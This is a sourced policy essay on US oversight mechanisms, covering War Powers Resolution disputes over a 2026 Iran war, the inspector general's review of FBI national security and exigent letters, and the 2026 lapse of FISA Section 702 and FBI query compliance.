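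Presidents of both parties had used this argument before. Just Security recounts that the Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, sometimes telling Congress that it considered a matter closed. President Obama filed near-weekly reports on air strikes against the Islamic State in 2014 before switching to a different legal basis, and President Biden did much the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias. Finucane calls this "salami-slicing". Reagan's lawyers did the reverse in 1986, treating ten months of activity as one operation so that notice could wait until the end. In both cases the executive branch decided what counted as a single operation, and it chose the definition that postponed its legal obligations.

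Officials also described later operations as separate from the war. On 4 May the military launched Project Freedom to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called it "separate and distinct" from the February campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US forces would shoot only if shot at first. Anderson traces this reasoning to an older executive-branch theory that troops who defend themselves during a lawful mission have not been "introduced" into hostilities.

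### The critics' answer

Critics attacked both the definition and the facts. According to the House committee report on the 1973 law, the drafters chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it was broader, and the word included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In a letter of 7 June, published by the Office of Senator Kelly (2026), 38 Democratic senators rely on the same passage. Bridgeman and Finucane concede that Congress's position would be stronger if it had put that definition in the statute.

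Anderson's argument holds without the committee report. The text covers imminent hostilities as well as those under way, and the executive branch has long interpreted this to include a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. Forces enforcing a blockade against a country that the President regularly threatens to bomb plainly face that risk. Section 5(b) also requires an end to the "use" of the forces, so a pause in the shooting is not enough.

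On the facts, critics pointed first to the blockade. The Supreme Court treated a blockade as proof of war in the Civil War-era *Prize Cases*, and the OLC called it a "belligerent act" during the Cuban missile crisis. The claim that there had been no exchange of fire was also hard to reconcile with the seizure of a ship on 19 April, although a lawyer might argue that only one side fired. That argument lost any force within days. On 4 May US forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats, and the next day General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

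The government's own statements also weakened its case. In an April memo, the State Department's legal adviser wrote that whether a conflict has ended depends on what the parties intend and do. The memo, which the government needed for its arguments under international law, described the conflict with Iran as "ongoing" since at least June 2025, according to POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped*, a commentary from a watchdog group. On the government's account, then, a few weeks of partial quiet after 7 April ended a conflict that months of quiet before February had not. And if the blockade or Project Freedom was a new operation, it should have led to a new notice. Anderson found no public sign of one, even though Congress had added a duty in 2023 to report any attack or hostilities that the older provisions did not cover.

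The critics have the much stronger argument. The administration's best point is precedent, but earlier presidents used the theory for short exchanges that they could present as unconnected, with no expectation of more. Having the stronger argument did not give the critics a way to enforce the limit. The law does not say who decides whether hostilities have ended, so the President decided first, and anyone who disagreed had to find a court or a majority in Congress to reverse the decision. Courts had dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without ruling on whether the President had broken it.

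Faster reporting to Congress would have changed none of this. The war was public from its first day, the notice arrived on time, and members had two months to prepare for the deadline.

If "hostilities" covers only fighting that puts American troops at risk, the 60-day limit is less likely to apply to a campaign as machines carry out more of it. In September 2025 the administration reported its first air strikes on alleged drug boats to Congress as though they were hostilities. In November it said the strikes were not hostilities, because it used mostly unmanned aircraft and the boats' crews were too far away to threaten Americans. The Obama administration made a related argument about Libya in 2011.

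### The votes

The War Powers Resolution lets any member force a vote on withdrawal, and opponents of the war did so repeatedly. Three sources record the main results: *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (Anderson, Brookings, 2026), *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) and *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (IANS, 2026).

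| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | Failed, 213–214 |
| 30 April | Senate | Failed, 47–50 |
| 19 May | Senate | Voted to move a withdrawal resolution out of committee |
| May | House | Failed on a tie |
| June | House | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | Adopted the House's resolution, 50–48 |
| July | House | Passed a second resolution |
| July | Senate | Rejected a similar one |
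| 15 September | House | Passed another, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Failed, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | Failed, 48–51 |

In June, both chambers, each with a Republican majority, directed President Trump, a Republican, to withdraw. Under the law as Congress wrote it in 1973, their votes would have ended the war. But they had passed a concurrent resolution, which has had no accepted legal force since *Chadha*. Trump accused those who voted for it of giving "comfort" to Iran and did not comply.

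By then Trump had signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran, on 17 June, but it soon collapsed. Zengerle (2026), in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, reports that Trump wrote to Congress again in July, stating that hostilities had resumed on the 7th. The administration regarded this letter as opening a new 60-day period. The letter is dated 10 July, three days after hostilities resumed, so it seems to have missed the 48-hour deadline, again with no visible consequence.

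At a Senate hearing that month, the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski objected that a President could now cancel the clock "just at the moment that it becomes legally inconvenient". Hegseth replied that the President had enough authority under Article II of the Constitution, which makes the President commander in chief, as reported in IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). If so, it hardly matters when the clock starts. Relying on Article II may have been prudent, since the second period ran out in early September by the administration's own count. The war was still going on in November, when voters gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The outgoing Senate rejected withdrawal again 16 days after the election.

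### Whether the law still changes conduct

Anderson argues that the 60-day limit still has some effect. Presidents interpret the law generously, but they also adjust the pace and scope of their operations to keep that interpretation defensible, a pattern Anderson calls "conspicuous compliance". They do this because open defiance would make a court more likely to step in, and because a long war needs money from Congress.

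There is good evidence that the law affected how officials explained the war. Trump told reporters that the limit was unconstitutional but left that claim out of the 1 May letter, and he told a Florida audience that he had been advised to say "military operation" instead of "war". There is less evidence that the law affected operations. The ceasefire came 24 days before the deadline, during a search for a settlement, and nothing in the sources suggests that the deadline prompted it. Trump suspended Project Freedom after two days, reportedly because foreign diplomats asked. Large-scale strikes resumed in July, two weeks after both chambers had voted for withdrawal. Officials seem to have adapted the legal argument to the operations more than the other way round.

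The effort to comply in form may also have made the casualty record less clear. POGO cites a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon moved four deaths and more than 200 injuries since 7 July from the category for the February campaign to one called "overseas operations". The change fits the claim of a new conflict, but it makes the war's total casualties harder to count, and POGO warns that it could affect the care of the wounded.

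The law had a clearer effect on Congress. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who had opposed earlier resolutions, switched sides on 30 April because, she said, fighting past the deadline would be unlawful. A member of the President's party can break ranks more easily over a missed legal deadline than by calling the war a mistake. A few Republicans who broke ranks made the June majority possible.

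Funding gives Congress more leverage than these votes do, but approving it can be read as authorising the war. In 1999 the Justice Department argued that Congress had authorised the bombing of Kosovo by paying for it. Murkowski asked Hegseth whether an $87.6 billion funding request could have the same effect, and he wanted to consult the Pentagon's lawyers before answering. Anderson advises members who vote for such money to state in the bill that it does not authorise hostilities. *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) points out that even with their new majority, Democrats will lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto on their own. Their best chance is therefore to use a bill that the President needs too much to veto.

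In early December, with government funding due to expire on the 11th, Democrats were negotiating for a ban on spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them, according to ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026). The ban would cover the blockade, which the administration had kept going while declaring hostilities over. White House officials were taking part in the talks, and some Republicans were sympathetic. The proposal would still allow defensive operations, with notice to Congress within three days of each. Trump has repeatedly described the whole war as defensive, so even if the proposal became law, the dispute could move from the meaning of "hostilities" to the meaning of "offensive".

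## Inspector-general review of the FBI's national security letters

A committee that receives a notice learns only what the agency put in it, but an inspector general can open the agency's files. Congress relied on that access in 2006, when it renewed the FBI's power to issue *national security letters* and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to find out how agents had used them. These letters are demands for records that FBI officials sign without going to a judge. The review exposed a shortcut that staff at FBI headquarters had been taking for more than three and a half years.

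### How the power grew

The FBI sends national security letters to telephone companies, banks, internet providers and credit agencies. An agent can use one to get the numbers a person called, the name on an account, bank transactions or a credit history, but not the content of calls or emails. The FBI usually forbids the recipient to tell anyone about the demand, and did so in 97 percent of a random sample of letters from 2006.

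Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, only a small group of senior headquarters officials could sign a national security letter, and the records it requested had to concern a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act of October 2001 let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign too. It also required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage, so agents could request records about people who were not themselves suspects.

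In field offices, an agent wrote a memorandum justifying the request, and a supervisor, the office's chief lawyer and a deputy head reviewed it before the head signed. They all worked for the head, so the office was acting under standing authority, without prior approval from an outsider.

The FBI's use of national security letters grew quickly. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) reports about 8,500 requests in 2000, 39,000 in 2003 and 56,000 in 2004. These figures count requests, and one letter can contain many. In one 2004 investigation, the FBI used nine letters to request subscriber details on 11,100 telephone numbers.

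### What the inspectors found in the files

The wider powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then renewed them on 9 March 2006 in a law that also required the review. Because the powers needed renewal, Congress had an occasion to demand a review that the FBI had no reason to seek.

Inspectors visited four large field offices and read 293 letters from 77 case files, covering 2003 to 2005. The FBI had issued about 44,000 letters in terrorism and counterintelligence cases over those years, so the inspectors read roughly one in 150. They chose the files by judgement, not at random.

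In 17 of the 77 files, or 22 percent, the inspector general found at least one possible violation of the law or the rules that the FBI had not reported. These files contained 22 unreported possible violations in all, while the entire FBI had reported only 26 in three years. FBI policy required staff to report possible violations to the Bureau's lawyers within 14 days of discovering them, and the lawyers then decided whether to inform the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the President.

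Ten of the 22 violations arose because a company sent the wrong records or too many, and nobody at the FBI reported it. Agents also confused two similar laws on credit records. In one counterintelligence investigation, they asked for full credit reports, which the law allowed only in terrorism cases. The inspectors found no deliberate violations in the sample, and they thought the FBI could usually have obtained the same information lawfully.

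The internal checks had nevertheless worked badly. In 60 percent of the files, staff had broken the FBI's own rules on approval and paperwork. Three of the four offices had kept no signed copies of their letters, so the inspectors could not fully check who had signed them. Some field-office lawyers were reluctant to question a request because they reported to the head of the office, whose deputies had already approved the investigation.

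### The exigent letters

The most serious misuse took place at headquarters, where staff bypassed national security letters. After the September 2001 attacks, FBI staff in New York began using "placeholder" letters to request records from a telephone company immediately, promising a grand jury subpoena later. Some of those staff then moved to a new headquarters unit that analysed telephone records. The unit sent its first such letter, later called an *exigent letter*, on 11 March 2003.

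Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit had sent at least 722 of the letters by November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Most cited an emergency and stated that prosecutors already had a request for a subpoena. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena. When inspectors checked the supporting papers for 25 of the letters, they could not confirm any of them. None of the signers had authority to sign a national security letter.

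The unit wanted records quickly. When officials asked for money to pay the telephone companies, they had complained of waiting weeks for records and promised "near real-time" service. Three companies placed employees in the unit's offices and gave them access to company databases. Staff soon found even the exigent letter too slow. They asked for records by email, by telephone or on a post-it note, and company employees sometimes let them look at the screen. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". When staff did want a letter, a company employee sometimes drafted it for them to sign.

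Some of these requests concerned grave threats. But many of the faster requests left little or no record, so nobody could later establish how many there were or what they were for. The same could happen with automated action if actions taken through the fast route are not logged.

FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004. They advised the unit to limit them to real emergencies and offered staff to speed up proper letters, but the unit never accepted the offer. The lawyers later approved a reworded version of the exigent letter. The first effect of the inspector general's review was more improper letters. In 2006, soon after the inspector general's staff began asking questions, counterterrorism officials signed the first of 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the FBI already had. The law does not allow retroactive letters, and officials did not disclose in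 any of the 11 that the FBI already held the records.

Unlike national security letters, orders for business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act required approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The earlier *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Fine, 2008) reported no illegal use of these orders in 2006, although the FBI twice received more than it had asked for. The court approved 47 applications that year, while the FBI made 49,425 requests by national security letter. Orders took an average of 147 days to process. Prior approval produced a cleaner record, but the process was too slow and handled too few requests to replace the letters.

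### The figures Congress received

Throughout this period, Congress received classified reports twice a year on the number of requests, but the totals were too low. The case files held 17 percent more letters and 22 percent more requests than the database FBI lawyers used to compile the reports.

Late data entry accounted for much of the gap. Each report covered six months, so if staff entered a request after the report had gone out, it appeared in neither that report nor the next. Almost 4,600 requests went unreported for this reason. Staff also left fields blank, which the software recorded as zero requests. The inspectors estimated that about 8,850 requests, or 6 percent of the total, were missing from the database, but they could not be sure because a computer failure had destroyed some of the data.

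By default, the software also recorded the person under investigation as not being a "US person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident. In 12 percent of the files, the database listed a US person as a non-US person, and the inspectors found no errors of the opposite kind. Members of Congress who worried about surveillance of Americans were therefore reading a figure that understated it.

Even accurate totals would not have revealed the exigent letters. The reports counted requests made by national security letter, so a request made on a post-it note would have appeared only if the FBI later issued a letter to cover it. The law also did not require the FBI to report requests for full credit reports. Even a careful reading of every report would have given a committee no reason to suspect the headquarters unit.

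### How long correction took

The table measures the delay from the first headquarters letter. The New York letters were older, but grand jury subpoenas generally backed them.

| Date | Event | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2003 | Headquarters unit sends its first exigent letter | – |
| Late 2004 | FBI lawyers learn of the practice | Nearly 2 years |
| 2006 | Inspector general's staff begin asking about it | About 3 years |
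| February–March 2007 | FBI receives the review, the inspector general publishes it, and the FBI bans the letters | 4 years |
| January 2010 | Inspector general reports on individual responsibility | Nearly 7 years |
| August 2014 | Inspector general reports that 10 of 41 recommendations still need work | More than 11 years |

The practice took far longer to discover than to begin correcting. According to a 2010 report by the Office of the Inspector General, the FBI did not order an end to it until it had received the review in February 2007. The FBI's own lawyers had known about the practice for more than two years by then, but now Congress and the public were about to learn of it too.

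The FBI then trained its agents, built a new system for tracking letters, set up a compliance office and moved the telephone companies' employees out of its offices. It eventually deleted records for nearly 20 percent of the telephone numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters. The Justice Department began its own checks of FBI investigations.

The FBI also examined a random tenth of its national security case files from 2003 to 2006. It found possible violations in 9.43 percent of letters, compared with 7.5 percent in the inspector general's earlier sample. That meant at least 640 possible violations in the files examined and perhaps 6,400 overall. Staff had reported fewer than 2 percent of them to headquarters as the rules required. The count was also incomplete, since inspectors who rechecked files at three offices found 15 more possible violations in files where the FBI had found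 none, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008).

Some evidence suggests that the review changed behaviour before it was published. FBI staff reported 84 possible violations in 2006, compared with 26 in the previous three years combined. Fine attributed much of the increase to the attention the review was attracting, along with better training and guidance. The increase casts doubt on self-reporting duties in general, because staff apparently complied with this one much better once an outsider was reading the files.

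Later progress was slower. In 2014 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI and the Justice Department had fully implemented 31 of 41 earlier recommendations, and it made ten more. According to the blog emptywheel, all ten were still open in a later list, although "open" can include recommendations that the department has not accepted or has not yet answered. The FBI's use of the letters also did not fall much. Security Magazine's *Audit Finds FBI Progress in Handling National Security Letters* gives 54,935 requests for 2010 and 46,648 for 2011, close to the level before the review. The inspector general had criticised how the FBI handled the letters but had never recommended that it use them less.

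### What the inspector general could compel

Fine's office could read FBI files, question FBI staff and subpoena documents from the telephone companies. It interviewed 31 of the 32 people who had signed exigent letters. But it could not order the FBI to halt the practice, delete records or discipline anyone.

The inspector general's office gave its evidence on individuals to Justice Department prosecutors, who declined to bring charges. It then assigned part of the blame to every level of the FBI, from the most senior officials to the analysts who signed the letters, and recommended that the Bureau consider discipline. The FBI was still considering discipline in April 2010, seven years after the first headquarters letter.

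The inspector general could not settle the law either. After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that telephone companies could in some circumstances hand over certain call records voluntarily, without legal process or an emergency. The Office of Legal Counsel, which in 1986 had defended President Reagan's decision not to tell Congress about his Iran operation, agreed. Fine warned that requests made this way would have none of the safeguards Congress had attached to national security letters, but he could only urge Congress to look into it. The FBI said it did not currently intend to use the full power.

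An inspector general's influence therefore depends on how other people react. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, a Texas Law Review article, lists the usual means: publicizing misconduct, provoking congressional anger and bad press, and referring cases to law enforcement. These means worked in 2007. Within two weeks, the Attorney General had praised the inspector general's work and ordered new safeguards (Department of Justice, 2007).

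### Can an insider protect rights?

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from such an office. The question matters because, as Sinnar (2012) explains in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, courts often refuse to hear national security cases and Congress struggles to get information. Courts refuse because the plaintiffs cannot show that the government harmed them, or because the evidence is a state secret. The letters fit this description closely, since people whose records the FBI had taken would rarely find out and so could hardly sue.

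Some scholars prefer controls inside the executive branch because insiders have better access and expertise. Others accept them only as a second best because courts and Congress do so little. In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), Sinnar argues that neither group had paid much attention to what internal oversight bodies do for individual rights, and examines inspectors general to find out.

*An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that inspectors general have uncovered and corrected intelligence abuses before, and cites Operation Chaos, a Vietnam-era CIA programme that opened files on thousands of Americans. It also argues that their position between Congress and the White House is valuable because both can use them to see into an agency.

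The FBI review supports the argument about access. The inspector general's staff found the exigent letters within months of starting work, when no court or committee had found them. The review gives much less support to the idea that an inspector general can replace a court. The inspector general could not refuse a request before the FBI obtained the records or order a remedy afterwards, as a court could have. The records for most of the telephone numbers stayed in FBI databases because the FBI judged that it had grounds to keep them. On this evidence, the office seems valuable mainly because it supplies facts that somebody with more power can act on, as the second-best view holds.

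### The office since January 2025

That value also depends on an inspector general being able to report bad news without losing the job. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A court found the dismissals improper but did not reverse them.

Congress would probably struggle to give inspectors general stronger protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a President may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The case did not concern inspectors general, but they work inside executive departments, where the President's claim to control is, if anything, stronger. A law allowing their removal only for misconduct would therefore face an obvious legal challenge.

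Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the common view that Trump has brought inspectors general under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct" and assigns much of the blame to Congress. It was written after Cheryl Mason, a Trump appointee, won the leadership of the inspectors general's council.

Inspectors' access to records has deteriorated in at least one department. The advocacy group Public Citizen quotes a letter from the Homeland Security inspector general telling congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work. The department had revoked or refused access to at least eight databases, in one instance impeding a criminal investigation. Without access to records at the FBI, inspectors could not have compared the case files with the totals sent to Congress.

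The Defense Department's inspector general can review military cyber operations, but the Secretary can use the national security exception to stop a review or block access to material. The Daily Beast's *The Signalgate Scandal Could Still Get Much Worse for Pete Hegseth* raised this point while the inspector general was examining Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. As Secretary, Hegseth had the power to stop that review, although no recent Secretary had used it.

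The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA have similar powers over their own inspectors general. Those offices were already vulnerable before 2025. In 2020 Trump dismissed the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, who had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Much of what these offices write is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how independent they remained in 2026. The congressional intelligence committees are better placed to find out. *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) urges the Congress that takes office in January to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies.

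## The expiry date on Section 702 surveillance and FBI searches of its data

Congress ordered the review of national security letters in a law that renewed expiring powers. It has used renewals of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in the same way. Section 702 lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and kept extending it until June 2026, when an extension failed in the House and the law lapsed. The surveillance continued and can lawfully go on until March 2027.

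### A yearly approval for the whole programme

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court one or more *certifications*. These describe the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism, and come with rules for choosing targets, storing data and searching it. If the court approves, agency staff choose the individual targets themselves for up to a year. They may target only foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have foreign intelligence. The government then orders phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications.

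The court thus approves the programme in advance, while the agencies have standing authority to pick targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The court issued two approvals and one refusal that year. In February it refused a new certification on drug trafficking because the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had not written the stricter legal test for Americans' information into their rules. The agencies changed the rules, and the court approved the certification in April.

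The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to a target. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations. But its staff can search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant if they have specific facts suggesting the search will find foreign intelligence. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches.

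### How the expiry date works

Opponents of a permanent law must get a repeal through both chambers and past a possible veto. Section 702 had an expiry date, so its supporters had to pass a renewal bill, and its opponents only had to block that bill in one chamber.

They did not manage it for 18 years. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), Congress renewed the law in 2012 without substantive change. In 2018 it required the FBI to record every search term linked to an American and to follow search rules that the court had reviewed. That renewal ran to the end of 2023, and Congress had not agreed on a successor by then, so it used the annual defense bill to move the expiry date to April 2024.

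The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 20 April 2024 renewed Section 702 for two years. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the act. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search for information about an American beforehand, except when life was at risk, and required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. The renewal also gave supporters of surveillance an opportunity to enlarge the programme. Drug trafficking became a permitted subject of foreign intelligence, and more kinds of company had to help with collection.

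### The lapse of June 2026

The Trump administration wanted to renew Section 702 for 18 months without reforms, but members of both parties resisted. Two days before the April 2026 deadline, the President signed an extension to 30 April (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*). On 30 April the House voted 261–111 to extend it for another six weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Neither extension settled the dispute over reform.

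A third extension failed in June, again with opposition from both parties. By then members were also arguing over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) had reported that this dispute could defeat the extension, so the lapse is not clear evidence of how members viewed the surveillance itself. It was the first lapse in the law's history, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

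Section 702 expired on 12 June, but a transition clause keeps "any order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own end date. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group whose calculation appears in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

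Companies must still hand over data in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that they keep their protection from lawsuits and that the surveillance court can still hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. A company could challenge a demand by arguing that the law behind it has expired. The court rejected a similar argument in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, and *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

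After March 2027, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court could hardly hear about 350,000 such cases a year, and many current targets would presumably not meet the test.

In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach it to the defense bill before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably demand reforms takes over. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also wanted to act before then. As of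 early December, Congress had not restored the law.

### Counting the FBI's searches

The figures below count search terms linked to Americans. They come from the annual transparency report and, for 2022, from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | Search terms | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | – |
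| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The series starts in 2022 because the FBI changed its method that year. It now counts each term once, however many times staff search for it, whereas the 2021 figure included duplicates. One American may still account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses, so the count is not a number of people. It also includes some foreigners' terms, because when staff search a list of 50 terms at once and one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

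Staff also mislabelled searches. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 with the wrong label, and in over 90 percent of these, staff had failed to mark a search for an American as one. Errors in the FBI's database for national security letters had also understated how many involved Americans. In 2022 and 2023, most labelling errors were searches for non-Americans marked as searches for Americans.

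A larger uncertainty affects the search counts for 2024 and 2025. While reading a foreign target's messages, an agent could use a filter to pick one of the target's contacts from a list and see only that person's communications. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count or audit it. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024. Just Security argues that the true number of searches and the overall compliance rate in those two years are therefore unknown. Goitein (2026) told Congress, in testimony published by the Brennan Center, that the actual number may be much higher.

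The FBI now records use of the filter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. For a time, though, its reporting had the same gap as with the exigent letters, because the unit it chose to report left out a quick way of getting the same information.

Congress had to debate renewal while the public could not read the court's latest opinion on these tools. In its March 2026 ruling, the court renewed the programme but objected to filters that the agencies had built, according to The American Prospect, citing a *New York Times* report. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December.

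### What improved compliance

For several years after 2008, Justice Department auditors found no significant problem with FBI searches. From about 2016 they found a growing number that broke the rules. Many came from *batch jobs*, in which one person gives one justification and the software searches for every term on a list. In one case staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Batch jobs resemble machine-speed action in that a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches before any auditor saw the first.

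The audits led the surveillance court to find in October 2018 that the FBI's search rules, as staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The renewal earlier that year also contributed to the ruling by requiring the government to submit separate search rules for the court's approval.

The FBI's first response did not work well. From 2019 its software asked for a reason before showing the results of a search for an American, but staff could choose a ready-made reason from a menu. Auditors kept finding improper searches, including some for members of Congress and for people arrested at protests. Part of the trouble was that the software included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched the data without knowing it. The designers had chosen this default because they did not want anyone to miss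 a threat.

In the summer of 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that users had to opt in, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches. That autumn the FBI made users write out their reasons, after the court criticised the menu. Auditors found better compliance in 2022 and 2023, and their 2023 reviews found no large batch that failed the legal test. The court agreed in April 2023 that the changes seemed to be working, but noted that auditors saw only a fraction of all searches.

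The FBI made these changes more than two years before the law was due to expire, in response to court orders and instructions from Justice Department leaders. The first improvement was therefore mostly due to the audits and the court.

The expiry date may have had more influence on what followed. In 2023, while it needed Congress to renew the law, the FBI introduced penalties for repeated careless searches and extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch of searches. It also removed Section 702 data from the system where staff had run many of the batches. The 2024 act's approval requirement followed in April of that year. The number of search terms fell by half in 2023 and by nine-tenths in 2024, but the changes came too close together to tell from the totals how much each contributed. The court was also still pressing the FBI, so the FBI might have made some of the 2023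 changes even without an expiry date.

One condition of the 2018 renewal failed for years. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several violations of the requirement. When the department reported that the FBI had made no crime-only searches for Americans in three months, the court said this "strains credulity". The 2024 act banned most crime-only searches, and the software now blocks a search if the user gives that purpose. This stops users from running a banned search because they forgot the rule, though they could still give a false purpose.

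### The latest inspection

The 2024 act also required an inspector-general review, which appeared in October 2025 and covers the year after the act took effect. Auditors had examined 9,089 searches for Americans in that period and found 127 that broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Sixty-eight of the 127 failed the legal test for a search, 37 of them because of typing errors and 18 because the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. In another 49, the user had not obtained a lawyer's approval first.

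This is a large improvement, but the rate covers only searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans, so it leaves out the untracked use of the filter. The inspector general also relied on the auditors' legal judgements instead of checking individual searches, and warned that one good year did not prove the problem was over.

Several FBI and Justice Department officials had the opposite worry, that staff were now avoiding searches they should make and could miss a threat. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, raised the same concern in 2026. Their statements don't establish how many useful searches staff have avoided.

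Some of the safeguards were already weakening. The internal audit office that the FBI set up in 2020 had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that the office would be merged into another division and lose its senior post. The duty to audit every search for an American was set to expire by 20 April 2026. Unless the department continues those audits voluntarily, the strictest check on the searches will have ended almost a year before the surveillance itself must end.

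### Routine renewals and cliffs

Critics of sunset clauses often say that renewal becomes routine, and the record of Section 702 partly supports them. Congress changed nothing of substance in 2012, and in 2023 it put the extension in a defense bill that few members could easily reject. More than 25 civil society groups objected to a repeat in November 2026, saying it would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure" for Congress to act without proper debate and a vote. But the 2018 and 2024 renewals added real conditions, and the 2026 lapse showed that members will sometimes refuse to renew.

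Another objection is that a deadline favours the executive, because members who want reforms can be blamed for any attack that follows a lapse. The officials who wrote to Congress in November warned that delay put American lives at risk. In 2026 such warnings did not get the administration the renewal without reforms that it wanted, but the lapse could still increase presidential power. Six days before it, two Republican committee chairs urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, "to remedy the gap". A President could change the rules in such an order without asking Congress.

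The expiry also removed the requirement in Sections 703 and 704 of FISA that the government get an individual court order before targeting an American abroad. Those sections lapsed on the same day because Congress had given the whole group of provisions one expiry date. Congress could avoid this by putting an expiry date on the surveillance power alone and making the safeguards permanent.

The transition clause makes the expiry less abrupt, but it also weakens the deadline. The government obtained the court's yearly approval a month before the April expiry, so opponents who blocked renewal could not stop collection for almost a year. The timing may not have been tactical, since the court had also ruled in March or April in the three previous years. Still, the administration could wait for a better bill, and the public saw no sudden loss of intelligence that might have tested the administration's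 warnings.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records with court approval, provides two earlier tests of an expiry date. It expired on 1 June 2015 after the Senate failed to agree on an extension. The next day President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which restored it but ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records after a six-month transition. The deadline gave reformers leverage, but they had other advantages. Edward Snowden had exposed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise it.

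Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020, and this time Congress did not bring it back. The Senate passed an amended renewal in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House never approved the final text. The FBI could still use the expired power in investigations that had begun before the deadline. For new investigations, it used an older, narrower law covering records from businesses such as hotels, car-hire firms and storage companies.

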